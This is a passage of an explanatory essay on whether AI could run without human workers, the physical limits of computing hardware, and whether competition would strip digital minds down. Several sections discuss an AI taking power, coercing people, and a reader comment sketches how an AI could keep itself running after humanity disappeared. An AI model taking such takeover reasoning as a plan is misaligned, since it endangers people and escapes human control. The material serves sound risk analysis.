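To stay switched on with hardware like today's, the AIs would first have to direct large numbers of robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings, and to replace whatever wears out. To grow, they could begin by improving their software so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once they ran out of such improvements, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants.

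To keep growing for a very long time, the AIs would also need substitutes for materials that ran short, and protection against disasters such as geomagnetic storms, in which solar activity disrupts power grids on Earth. Cotra thinks this would require science well beyond what humans know, and that the hardware might eventually consist of microscopic machines that reproduce like bacteria.

This standard is much harder to meet than survival. Machines that kept a fixed number of data centres running for two hundred years would fall short of it if they couldn't expand. Meeting it also depends on what people have installed, as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be able to run a power station and still lose power, because its owners had left human operators in charge and there were no robots on site. Cotra expects only a short delay between AI being able to do such work and being set up to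 do it, since AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the path into three stages. *Adequacy* is the first point at which machines in a given industry could produce anything without people. *Parity* comes when removing the AI would hurt output more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. No major industry has reached even adequacy. A modern farm would lose well over 90% of its yield without its machines, but it would lose all of it without people, because no one would operate the tractors. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and will get through all three stages before AI hardware production does.

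### How long would it take?

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars, puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it will never happen. In their 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, most of this difference came from their different views on robots.

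Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. Nobody will want to buy a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week. The body's cells also repair themselves, so a cut finger heals, and we don't know how to manufacture anything similar. Lee compares this to flight, where aeroplanes beat birds in many ways but engineers are nowhere near building something that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch.

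Durability matters even more when robots have to maintain one another. A factory that makes 10 million robots a year can support a workforce of 100 million if each lasts ten years, but only about 190,000 if each lasts a week. Robots must also last long enough to build their own replacements, or the workforce will shrink. If making one robot takes 5,000 hours of robot work, including all the mining and transport, then robots that break for good after 2,000 hours can't replace themselves, however many there are.

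Cotra accepts that poor hands or sensors may limit what robots can do. But if their main weakness is their intelligence, as she suspects, better AI would make existing robots far more useful.

Lee expects that going from a good working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots will take 10 to 20 years. As an example of slow adoption, he cites Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. Six years before the debate, the robots already worked well, and Lee thought they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

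Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate the trend if everybody agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but not that reliability improves predictably too. The arithmetic supports Cotra's forecast if the trend has already begun. Starting from the roughly 60,000 humanoids forecast for 2026, annual doubling would bring the total ever made past 100 million in 2036. If output kept tripling, as it is forecast to do this year, that would happen in 2033. But these totals include robots that have broken.

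Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, it could take the rest of humanity decades to get the fabs running again. He reasons that thousands of people in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra replies that AI could acquire this knowledge before it was needed, because companies would profit from training systems to do those jobs. A sufficiently intelligent AI could also read textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Companies are already recording some of the knowledge as data. TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026) describes a platform on which Samsung shares production-line data with equipment and parts suppliers in real time, as groundwork for a fab without workers. Such data records settings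 and faults, but perhaps not why an experienced engineer thought to change a particular setting to prevent a fault.

Trial and error would also be slow in this industry, however intelligent the AI. A wafer takes months to pass through hundreds of steps, so a mistake in an early step may go unnoticed for a long time while the machine repeats it on many more wafers.

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that automating a TSMC fab would be far more profitable than automating lunch delivery. Lee wasn't sure. A company would save some salaries, but it wouldn't make many more chips if workers aren't what limits production. He also supposed that most routine fab tasks were automated long ago and that the remaining workers fix what goes wrong. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more fabs. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and a shortage of trained workers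 is one obstacle to expanding elsewhere. Lee agreed that more fabs would be very profitable. Samsung's new robotics team suggests that Cotra is right about the incentive to automate fabs, but it doesn't yet show that the effort will succeed.

The incentive is weaker further up the chain, where Collier pointed out that there may be little reward for automating the production of each of the thousands of products a fab indirectly relies on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of this work, learning many physical skills at once as language models did with mental ones. Lee expects companies to keep buying cheap specialised machines that do 95–99% of a job and paying a person to do the rest. That could make the economy much more productive without bringing AI any closer to self-sufficiency. Lee will therefore take it as an early sign that he was wrong if there are soon many humanoid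 robots that are cheap and easy to repair, even if their hands are still poor.

### How many people does AI need now?

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently keep AI going, and Lee didn't dispute it. Nobody has counted them, and it would be hard to do because most of them also do work unrelated to AI. A lorry driver may carry copper for a data centre one day and for a block of flats the next, so the total depends heavily on whether to count the driver as a full worker or count only the share of their time spent on AI.

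Cotra and Lee disagree more about how few people could do the remaining human work. Cotra imagines millions of robots, with only thousands of people doing what the robots can't. These people wouldn't need training, since the AI could watch through cameras on their heads and tell them what to do through earpieces. Lee thinks an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the people, if they were willing, but that it would need far more of them. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect fibres, and be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there gets stuck. Even if each job is tiny, they are too far apart for one person to do them all.

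Cotra would like researchers to map the whole chain and track how the number of people AI needs changes over time. She cares about this because an AI might try to take power. An AI that needs ten million people has to keep a large part of society functioning and cooperative, while one that needs a few hundred could manage with volunteers or people it had coerced.

Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might get by with hardly any conventional robots, by directing laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently clever AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. Neither had evidence to settle this, because it depends on how fast a mind far above human level could invent technology that doesn't exist.

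### If the workforce disappeared

AI Impacts argues that an AI that depends on people has a reason not to harm them, in response to the fear that a powerful AI might suddenly kill everybody. If it killed everybody, power stations would stop without their operators. Its chips would last about five to seven years, and the people who knew how to make new ones would be dead. The AI would probably have destroyed itself as well.

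The AI could try to learn all the necessary skills first. AI Impacts replies that the AI couldn't be confident in those skills without practice, and that people would notice it practising chipmaking or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying. The AI could also try to persuade or force the right people to keep working, but there are many of them, in many countries. The argument also depends on the AI caring about the distant future. An AI that didn't might not mind running down, although it would also have less reason to seize power.

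The weak point is that an AI might not have to practise in secret. If Cotra is right about the incentives, companies will train AI to run fabs and power stations and will pay for the robots, so the AI would get its practice through ordinary commercial work before it could do without people.

A reader's comment under the post objects instead that AI Impacts never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses some obvious partial solutions. One would be to use what people had left behind. An AI would only need a good chance of having a working chip factory before its chips ran out. Suppose it ran on a tenth of the world's AI chips and stored the rest. If each set lasted six years, and the stored chips didn't deteriorate, the supply would last sixty years. The storage assumption is optimistic, but sixty years is longer than Lee thinks people would need to restart the industry.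 Solar panels could supply electricity without fuel or a grid, and there would be plenty to spare with every factory and home switched off.

Under those conditions, an AI as capable as a good engineer might start with a few chips, some panels and two working robots, and use the robots to collect parts for more. But it would need capable robots from the beginning. If the only ones available couldn't reliably plug in a cable, or wore out before building their replacements, the AI couldn't keep itself running even with a warehouse full of spare chips.

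## What is the simplest hardware a digital mind could run on?

"Simplest" can mean at least three things: the hardware has few layers of simulation between its physics and the mind, it uses little energy and matter per thought, or it is small. A small machine may be enough if the mind's program is small, but the program's size depends more on what the mind has to do than on what engineers can build.

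Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) illustrate the layers in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* with a quantity that shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, such as the temperature difference between a cup of tea and the room. A digital computer stores the current value, calculates a small change, adds it and repeats. An analog computer uses a circuit whose voltage falls according to the same equation. An engineer sets the starting voltage and reads the answer from the voltage as it falls.

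A brain emulation on today's chips would be at the other extreme. Its transistors would act as logic gates, the gates would do arithmetic, the arithmetic would reproduce the electrical activity of neurons, and only that activity would amount to a mind. An AI built from scratch has no neurons to reproduce, so it would need one fewer layer.

### Can a mind change hardware?

Looking for the simplest hardware makes sense only if a mind can move to it. Today's AI models can, since companies already run the same model on chips of different designs. It is less clear whether a mind that began in a brain could, because living tissue may do something that chips can't.

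Brains work with continuous quantities, such as chemical concentrations, while digital computers work only with discrete ones. In theory, a machine that could store numbers with infinitely many digits could solve problems no digital computer can. But Ulmann and colleagues explain that this advantage disappears once the machine has to tolerate even tiny disturbances, as every brain does. Analog and digital machines can then compute exactly the same functions, though one may need far more energy than the other.

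The philosopher John Searle objected that simulating something doesn't produce it, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. He may be right about consciousness, but this is a poor objection to the abilities of machines, because thinking often produces information, and a proof found by a simulated mathematician is still a real proof.

*Mortal Computation* (2023), by Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston, argues that general AI may need software that can't be separated from its hardware, as in living things. The term comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who calls a computation mortal if it depends on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. The models of 2026 are evidence against a strict version of the paper's claim, since they can move freely between chips and already surpass people in some fields.

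*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) makes a related argument. Suppose that consciousness is a computation, and that some animal nobody could program, perhaps a mouse, is conscious. Anything that runs a program must be able to carry out the program's basic instructions, and a mouse can't. So the computation that makes the mouse conscious isn't a program, and no present-day AI is likely to be conscious.

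The weak point in Kleiner's argument is that it defines a program by the instructions it is built from. An abacus and a pocket calculator can both add 2 and 3 without sharing any instructions, and a mouse's brain and a computer might also carry out the same computation in different ways. Kleiner concedes that an ordinary computer might realise a mortal computation. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't limit what an unconscious machine could do.

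### The least energy a thought can cost

Ordinary computers constantly erase information because they overwrite old results with new ones. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat.

To see why, imagine a box that holds a single gas molecule and has a removable wall across the middle. If the molecule is on the left, the box stores a 0, and if it is on the right, a 1. To erase the bit, someone has to get the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. They can take out the wall and slowly push a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. The molecule keeps hitting the piston and pushing back, with an average pressure of kT/V. Here T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), V is the volume the molecule can move in, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.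 Adding up the work as the volume falls from V to V/2 gives

work = kT × ln(V ÷ V/2) = kT ln 2

The molecule is no hotter than before, so all of this work has left the box as heat. A cleverer device couldn't avoid releasing this heat, because erasing turns two possible states into one. That lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much.

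At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, the limit of kT ln 2 is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second, and it is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures at this limit. Physicists have tested the limit since 2012 by moving a microscopic bead between two positions, and the heat came close to kT ln 2 only when they moved the bead slowly.

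### Brains and chips

In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) compares how many operations different systems get out of a joule.

| System | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| El Capitan supercomputer, high-precision arithmetic | 5.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Nvidia B200 chip (2024), peak with 16-bit numbers | 4 × 10¹² |
| Nvidia R200 chip (2026), peak with 4-bit numbers | 2.5 × 10¹³ |
| Nvidia B200 chip (2024), peak with 4-bit numbers | 4 × 10¹³ |
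| Human brain | 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Landauer limit at 300 kelvins | 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit erasures |

Chips perform more operations per joule when they use less precise numbers, such as 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. The peak figures also leave out much of the energy that real systems spend on cooling, networks and fetching data from memory. Sharma therefore uses 10¹² operations per joule as a realistic figure for AI in 2026. The R200 has a lower peak efficiency than the older B200 because its power consumption roughly doubled. Its claimed advantage comes mostly from moving data more efficiently.

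Estimates of how many operations the brain performs vary widely because researchers disagree about what to count. Counting only the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons, gives about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Including the processing inside each neuron's branches and the slower chemical signals raises this to as much as 10¹⁷. At a middle estimate of 10¹⁶, realistic AI hardware would need 10 kilowatts to do as many operations as the brain does on 20 watts. At the lowest estimate, it would need one kilowatt. Hardware that performed this many operations would not necessarily produce a mind.

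The middle value puts the brain at 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 1/700,000 of the Landauer limit. Yet Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, conclude that the brain has reached 79% of the limit. Almost all of the difference between the two figures comes from how they count.

| | Sharma | Ma and Guo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations a second | 10¹⁶ | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | 624 |
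| Bits erased in each operation | in effect 1 | 128 | 128 |
| Power included | 20 watts | 3 watts | 6.7 |

The three ratios multiply to about 530,000. Ma and Guo count only the 3 watts they attribute to computing and communication, which is reasonable if the question is how efficiently neurons compute. Their other two choices are much harder to defend. Their count of operations is the highest estimate from their own theory of how neurons store information, which they developed largely from simulations of very small groups of neurons. They also treat each operation as arithmetic on 64-bit numbers that erases 128 bits, and there is no evidence that neurons do this. They take the result as support for their theory because it falls just within the limit, but that is very weak evidence, even though a result beyond the limit would have shown the theory to be wrong.

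Sharma warns that the rows of the first table count different things, since one arithmetic operation involves many bits. If each of the brain's operations erased 100 bits, the gap would shrink from 700,000 to about 7,000. A machine at the Landauer limit could then match the brain's 10¹⁶ operations a second on 0.003 watts. So a machine could probably do the same work as the brain with much less energy, though nobody knows how much of that saving engineers could achieve.

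The potential savings in matter are even larger. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, cites a molecular memory design that would hold 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. Sharma puts the brain's memory at about 10¹⁵ bytes, which at that density would fit in a cube about a tenth of a millimetre wide.

Physics allows still denser storage, but it would be hard to use. *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* (Lloyd, 2001) describes an "ultimate laptop" that stores 10³¹ bits. It would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would look like a plasma at a billion degrees. Ordinary computers use many particles per bit to keep each bit stable.

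### Why a mind can't be any size

A very small, fast computer would vaporise from its own heat. One that held 10¹² bits in a cubic centimetre and erased each of them 10¹⁵ times a second would give off almost three million watts, even at the Landauer limit.

A large computer has trouble losing heat. Doubling the width of a solid ball of chips gives it eight times the volume in which to produce heat, but only four times the surface from which to lose it. If the ball cools only by radiating into space, its greatest possible radius is

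R = 3σT⁴ ÷ P

where T is its temperature, P is the heat produced in each cubic metre, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Sandberg's later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* works this out for 3,600 kelvins, near the point where any molecular material melts. A ball that produced heat as densely as a chip could be no more than 29 centimetres in radius, while one that produced heat like a brain could reach 2 kilometres. At body temperature the second figure falls to 11 centimetres, a little larger than a human head.

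Coolant can carry heat out of a larger machine, but the pipes take up space. In one of the post's examples, a computer about a kilometre in size has only about a thousandth of its volume left for computing.

Signals also take longer to cross a larger machine. A computer that has to synchronize all its parts every billionth of a second can be only centimetres across. One the size of a planet could update all its parts together about 25 times a second. A planet-sized mind could still be possible, because small regions could work quickly on their own while slower processes coordinated them. Human brains do something similar, with fast systems handling most perception and movement and slower ones acting when needed. But a mind in which every part needed immediate information about every other part would have to be small or slow.

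Sandberg combines these limits in a design for a "Jupiter brain", a computer on the scale of a planet. The design, called Zeus, is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and about 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Most of it is wiring. If each processor needs about 100 connections, and 1% of them go to distant parts of the sphere, the processors fill only a layer 1,350 metres deep at the surface. The human brain has a similar layout, with much of its processing in a thin outer layer and long-distance wiring underneath.

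Zeus runs at 4 kelvins, where erasing a bit takes 1/75 as much energy as at room temperature. On Earth this would save no energy overall, because refrigerating Zeus would use at least as much energy as the low temperature saves. Deep space is already at about 3 kelvins, so Zeus needs no refrigerator there. But an object this cold radiates very weakly, so Zeus can get rid of only about 10¹⁰ watts of heat, equal to the output of ten large power stations. That allows 2.6 × 10³² erasures a second.

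At 300 kelvins, the same sphere could radiate nearly 50 million times as much heat and erase about 600,000 times as many bits, but it would need nearly three times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The most energy-efficient machine is therefore not the most powerful, so the better choice depends on whether a mind is short of energy or time.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer doesn't have to erase at every step. An ordinary adder that turns 3 and 5 into 8 loses information, because 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. If it keeps the 3 along with the 8, it can recover the 5, so no information is lost. This is called reversible computing.

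Engineers could in principle make any computation reversible. The machine computes the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs backward to undo the computation. Sandberg cites a proof that this needs only somewhat more time and memory than ordinary computation.

Reversible machines also produce less heat when they run slowly. In the later post's model, slowing a computer to about 3% of its speed cuts its heat output a thousandfold. The largest ball that could cool itself would then be a thousand times wider, with a billion times the volume. Even with each part running at 3% speed, the ball would do about 30 million times as much computing. Its parts would be less able to act together, however, because the ball's width would have grown by a much larger factor than the distance signals can cover in one step.

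Reversible computing can't avoid erasure completely, because correcting an error erases information by turning several possible wrong states into one right state. A higher energy barrier E holding each bit in place can make errors caused by heat very rare, since the chance of an error is proportional to e^(−E/kT). For a barrier as strong as a chemical bond at room temperature, this factor is about one in 30 billion. At 4 kelvins such errors practically vanish, but cosmic rays can still flip bits, so Zeus has a shield against them.

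A mind also has to take in information from the outside world. A camera image arrives without a record of how to undo it, so storing the image uses up blank memory. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) points out that blank memory is a resource. A machine given an unlimited supply could learn any amount while giving off almost no heat, but the Landauer limit applies again once the calculation includes the energy needed to prepare that memory or clear it for reuse. A mind could therefore use very little energy while spending centuries on one mathematical problem, but it would have to keep erasing memory if it watched a busy street.

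Existing hardware uses a modest version of the same idea. An ordinary circuit turns all the energy used to charge and discharge a component into heat. Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues built a chip whose supply voltage rises and falls gradually, so that part of the charge flows back to the supply for reuse (*An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, 2025). It used 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy than an equivalent ordinary design. The chip had only 16 artificial neurons, and its task was to identify which of four directions an arrow pointed in.

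### Mortal computation

Digital chips represent 0 and 1 by voltages far enough apart that small differences between transistors don't matter. The same file therefore works on every chip of a given design, but keeping software separate from hardware in this way takes extra energy and very precise manufacturing. In a 2022 paper that Kleiner quotes, Hinton proposed giving up that separation.

Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying signals by weights and adding the results. An analog chip can store each weight as the conductance of a tiny device and represent each signal as a voltage. The current through a device equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up where the wires join. A grid of a million devices does a million multiplications at once, and the chip doesn't use energy fetching the weights because each device both stores a weight and multiplies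 by it.

No two devices are exactly alike, so an engineer who sets a weight to 0.50 on two chips may get 0.47 on one and 0.54 on the other. Hinton proposes training each chip separately, so that its weights suit its own flaws and may even make use of them. Those weights would be of little use on any other chip, so what the chip has learned "dies with the hardware", in Hinton's words.

An analog mind could still teach another one. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) describes how a younger analog computer could learn to imitate an older one's outputs, but calls this kind of education "slow and painful". The younger computer would learn what the older one did in the cases it saw, but might behave differently in others.

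The simplest hardware could therefore give a digital mind something like a mortal body. The mind wouldn't need arms or legs, but it would depend on one physical object it couldn't leave. It couldn't restore itself from a backup or keep running elsewhere during repairs. Repair would matter to it much as medicine matters to people, and it would have good reason to avoid physical dangers such as fire. Such a mind would be closer to Čapek's and Asimov's robots than to a model that a company can load onto any suitable chip.

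### What copying is worth

*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) argues that efficient hardware has to be mortal, because large efficiency gains require using a device's natural physics, which unavoidably ties each network to its own hardware. Later evidence suggests that the tie can be strong or weak.

Jin and Chaffey (2026), in *The Reciprocal tau-Cell*, simulated small analog circuits that learned to tell three species of iris apart from flower measurements. Weights copied from software still gave 93.3% accuracy with the mismatch expected between transistors of their chosen size. Median accuracy fell to 86.7% and then 76.7% with the larger mismatches expected of smaller transistors. The four worst circuits scored between 53% and 63%, but recovered to between 88% and 96% after learning on their own hardware. Making an analog chip smaller can therefore save matter,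 but it can also make what the chip learns harder to copy to another chip, so that learning may be lost if the chip fails.

Raghav and colleagues had less trouble with real hardware. They trained a network in software, built its weights into a chip's design and tested five copies. The copies were only 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the software. The design saves energy by using the chip's natural physics, and its knowledge would survive the loss of any one copy. But it can't learn anything new, because its weights are fixed in metal.

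Engineers can also model a chip's flaws in the software that trains the network. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) reports that this restored the network's accuracy to that of an ideal one. The method should work best for distortions shared by every chip of a design. Random differences between chips would require measuring each chip separately, which might cost more than letting it learn.

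Analog memory has other drawbacks for a mind that keeps learning. According to *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), the devices last between a million and a billion updates, although reading them causes almost no wear. If a mind updated each connection once a second, its connections would wear out in 12 days to 32 years. Ulmann and colleagues add that weights can drift on their own, so a chip may need occasional retraining. Converting signals between analog and digital form can also take more energy than the analog calculation.

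Suppose an analog chip uses a tenth of the energy of a digital one, and each retraining uses as much energy as running the digital chip for 100 days. If the analog chip's weights stay accurate for 200 days, it saves 180 days' worth of the digital chip's energy between retrainings, which is more than the 100 days' worth that retraining uses. If the weights drift too far after 60 days, it saves only 54 days' worth, so it uses more energy overall than the digital chip.

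Even a large energy saving might not make up for losing the ability to copy a mind. Hinton points out that thousands of identical digital models can pool what they learn, like the robot cats described earlier, by averaging the changes to their weights, while mortal minds would have to teach one another through examples. Backpropagation, the standard way to train digital networks, also works much better at large scale than any method yet found for analog hardware. Hinton concluded that large digital systems are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge, though they use more energy. According to ArnoldIT's *Mortal Computation* (2022), he had already said that year that mortal computers would not replace digital ones.

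Copying is most useful to a mind that has to learn a great deal and then work in many places, as a superintelligence probably would. It is less useful to a small device that does one job in one place for years. Jin and Chaffey have such devices in mind, for example sensors that learn on site. A large mind could also combine the two kinds of hardware, with a digital master that stores what the mind knows and analog chips that each learn to imitate part of the master. If a chip failed, the mind would lose only what that chip had learned and not yet passed on.

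## Would competition strip minds down to what their work requires?

A mind may be able to run on far less hardware than it would need today, and an emulated person may be able to work without a body, a sex drive or a love of music, but that doesn't mean anyone will make these changes. People who expect minds to become as lean as their work allows usually argue that selection will make them so, because minds that do the same work for less money will multiply until the others can no longer earn enough to keep running.

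### The selection argument

The argument has four premises:

1. **Variation.** Some minds do the same work at lower cost than others, and their copies inherit this advantage.
2. **Copying.** The more a mind earns above its cost, the more copies of it somebody makes.
3. **Scarce resources.** There isn't enough hardware and energy for every mind that somebody would like to run.
4. **No authority that prevents it.** Nobody is both able and willing to stop the cheaper minds from spreading.

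If all four hold for long enough, minds will lose whatever doesn't help them earn their keep.

Even small advantages matter because they compound. Suppose two kinds of mind do equal work and start in equal numbers, but one costs 10% less. Its owners spend the savings on more copies, so the ratio of its numbers to the other's grows by about 10% in each cycle of earning and copying. After 50 cycles it outnumbers the other by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117 to 1.

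| Extra growth per cycle | Ratio after 50 cycles | Cycles to reach 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 117 to 1 | 49 |
| 1% | 1.6 to 1 | 463 |
| 0.1% | 1.05 to 1 | 4,608 |

Hanson expects an economy of ems to double every few weeks and the age of ems to last a year or two. If a cycle takes two weeks, 50 cycles take just under two years, so a 10% advantage could be decisive within that time. A simulated body that added only 0.1% to an em's cost, one of the estimates given earlier, would survive much longer, because selection would need about 177 years to increase the ratio of bodiless to embodied ems a hundredfold.

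Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* illustrates the argument with an experiment the biologist Sol Spiegelman published in 1967. Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated this many times. After 74 rounds, the RNA had lost more than four fifths of its length. It no longer had to make a protein coat or infect anything, and the strands that copied themselves fastest had taken over.

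The experiment shows selection removing useless parts, but those strands only had to copy themselves. A mind in a market also has to do work that customers will pay for, and it isn't obvious which parts of a mind that work requires.

### Would a leaner mind work as well?

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines two ways that competition could remove what people value in minds. In the first, people have uploaded their minds as brain emulations, and engineers have learned to isolate particular abilities as modules and connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more.

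An uploaded person might then see no reason to know arithmetic when they can rent a module to do their accounts. Later they rent a language module to put their thoughts into words, and an executive module to make decisions that serve their goals. Some people still do these things themselves, like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out.

Bostrom calls these people "mindless outsourcers". Each purchase makes sense to the person making it, but the result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom thinks this would be a disaster because nobody would be left to benefit from the wealth. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological people, and thinks a mind on silicon could matter just as much.

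Bostrom concedes that the most efficient unit might be a bundle of abilities of roughly human size. The mathematics, language and executive modules might have to be fitted to one another, in which case standardized modules would hardly work at all. This is the strongest argument for a lasting human-scale mind, because it doesn't depend on anyone being fond of human nature.

Bostrom compares the question to the economist Ronald Coase's question of why companies employ people instead of hiring a different contractor for every task. Finding, instructing and checking all those contractors would often cost more than employing somebody who already knew the business. Suppose a general mind does a job with 100 units of computing, while specialised modules can do the separate parts with 60. The modules use less computing overall if dividing up the job and fitting the results together takes another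 20 units, but more if it takes 50.

Nobody knows these costs for digital minds. Bostrom suspects that human-type minds may be best only under the constraints of human neurology, since brains can't copy a skill or exchange their contents at high speed. Digital minds could do both, so the best set of abilities for one of them might be much smaller or much larger than a person's. A mind could also have a human range of abilities without human feelings, so the argument supports the survival of broad abilities more than the survival of love or humour.

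In Bostrom's second scenario, "all-work-and-no-fun", workers may remain conscious but lose the things people enjoy for their own sake, such as games, friendship, art and sport. Our ancestors' interest in these things helped them survive and reproduce, but in a future economy the most successful minds might do nothing but dull work, "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

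Art and play might survive competition because they are ways of showing off. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because a sickly bird couldn't grow one, and dancing and telling jokes may likewise advertise fitness and intelligence. Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on this. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce without sex. An auditor could inspect a digital mind directly, as a bank looks at a borrower's accounts rather than their watch. Finally, the displays that did survive might have no value in themselves, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth in potlatch ceremonies.

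The point about auditing is especially strong for copied minds. An employer who has already used a thousand identical copies of a worker has good evidence of what the next one can do, and little need for it to show its ability through something like a clever joke.

### Copying and scarce resources

Copying is the easiest of the four premises to accept for digital minds. Bostrom observes that people don't try very hard to have as many descendants as possible. If they did, men would compete to donate to sperm banks. Children also take many years to grow up. For both reasons, the economy has been able to grow faster than the population, which has raised average incomes.

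A population of uploads could double in days or less. If a few of them wanted to copy themselves as many times as possible, their copies would want the same and soon form the majority. Average income would then fall until most minds could barely pay for their hardware. A government that guaranteed an income to every new copy would quickly go bankrupt.

Companies, rather than the models themselves, decide how many copies of today's AI models to run. They run as many as they can use or sell, so a model spreads by being useful to somebody, whatever goals it may have. This is still selection, but customers and owners determine which traits it favours.

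Scarcity doesn't necessarily drive less efficient minds to extinction. Bostrom distinguishes minds that lose their resources and die out from minds that merely become a shrinking share of the population. In the earlier example, the less efficient kind could be outnumbered 117 to 1 after 50 cycles and still be as numerous as at the start. A community of emulated people who owned their hardware could go on making music while more efficient minds filled the rest of the solar system.

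Bostrom doubts that such a community could protect its property forever against much more powerful competitors. Even if it could, he would consider the outcome a disaster, because the other minds would use up resources that could have supported many more worthwhile lives. But humanlike minds would still survive in that future.

Readers discussing *Superintelligence 18*, a guide to part of Bostrom's later book, considered a law to protect such communities by treating all copies of one person as a single citizen, with one vote and one basic income. A family of copies that multiplied recklessly would impoverish only itself. Other readers objected that hard-working families could still gain an advantage over the rest through politics, hacking or war. Most individuals might also live in poor families, because those families would have the most members. The law would therefore need a powerful authority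 to enforce it.

### Could anyone stop it?

Bostrom concludes that a society couldn't prevent ruthlessly efficient minds from appearing. Some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to multiply, and others might come to want this as they learned or altered themselves.

The alternative is to change the incentives. A government could ban outsourcing, but Bostrom prefers taxing it and subsidising minds that live humanlike lives. With a tax, minds would still outsource the tasks where they gained most from doing so.

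People who valued humanlike minds could pay for them privately, but Bostrom doubts this would be enough. Their descendants might stop caring about humanlike minds. Stronger minds might steal the funders' property or get laws passed in their own favour. And if a million people all want humanlike minds to exist in the distant future, each can leave the others to pay.

A country that taxed its most productive minds would also fall behind countries that didn't. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level, could control this kind of evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a lasting alliance, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that people everywhere enforced. Because a singleton would have no outside competitors, it could protect less productive ways of life.

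Bostrom acknowledges the obvious danger that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could limit copying, but thinks it would need surveillance that is hard to manage. Sotala expects all such efforts to fail.

A singleton may not be necessary if competition is mild. Many countries limit working hours and ban child labour, and harsher competitors haven't eliminated those countries. Their advantages in technology, trade and defence matter more than the hours of work they give up. Bostrom's argument is more convincing for minds that double every few days, because even a small handicap would add up quickly.

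Bostrom also describes how humanlike minds might survive without anyone planning it. If minds fought over resources, the sides probably wouldn't split cleanly between humanlike and efficient minds, so some humanlike minds could end up in the winning alliance. Technology for inspecting minds might then let the alliance's members make permanent promises to one another. Bostrom considers this a wasteful and risky way to reach much the same result as a singleton. He doesn't predict any of these outcomes, and sees no strong reason to think that evolution will or won't lead to them by default.

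### How long would emulated people stay human?

Emulated people would have the most human nature to lose, and Hanson expects them to keep most of it. But Scott Alexander argues on Slate Star Codex that a few simple changes would make them unrecognisable.

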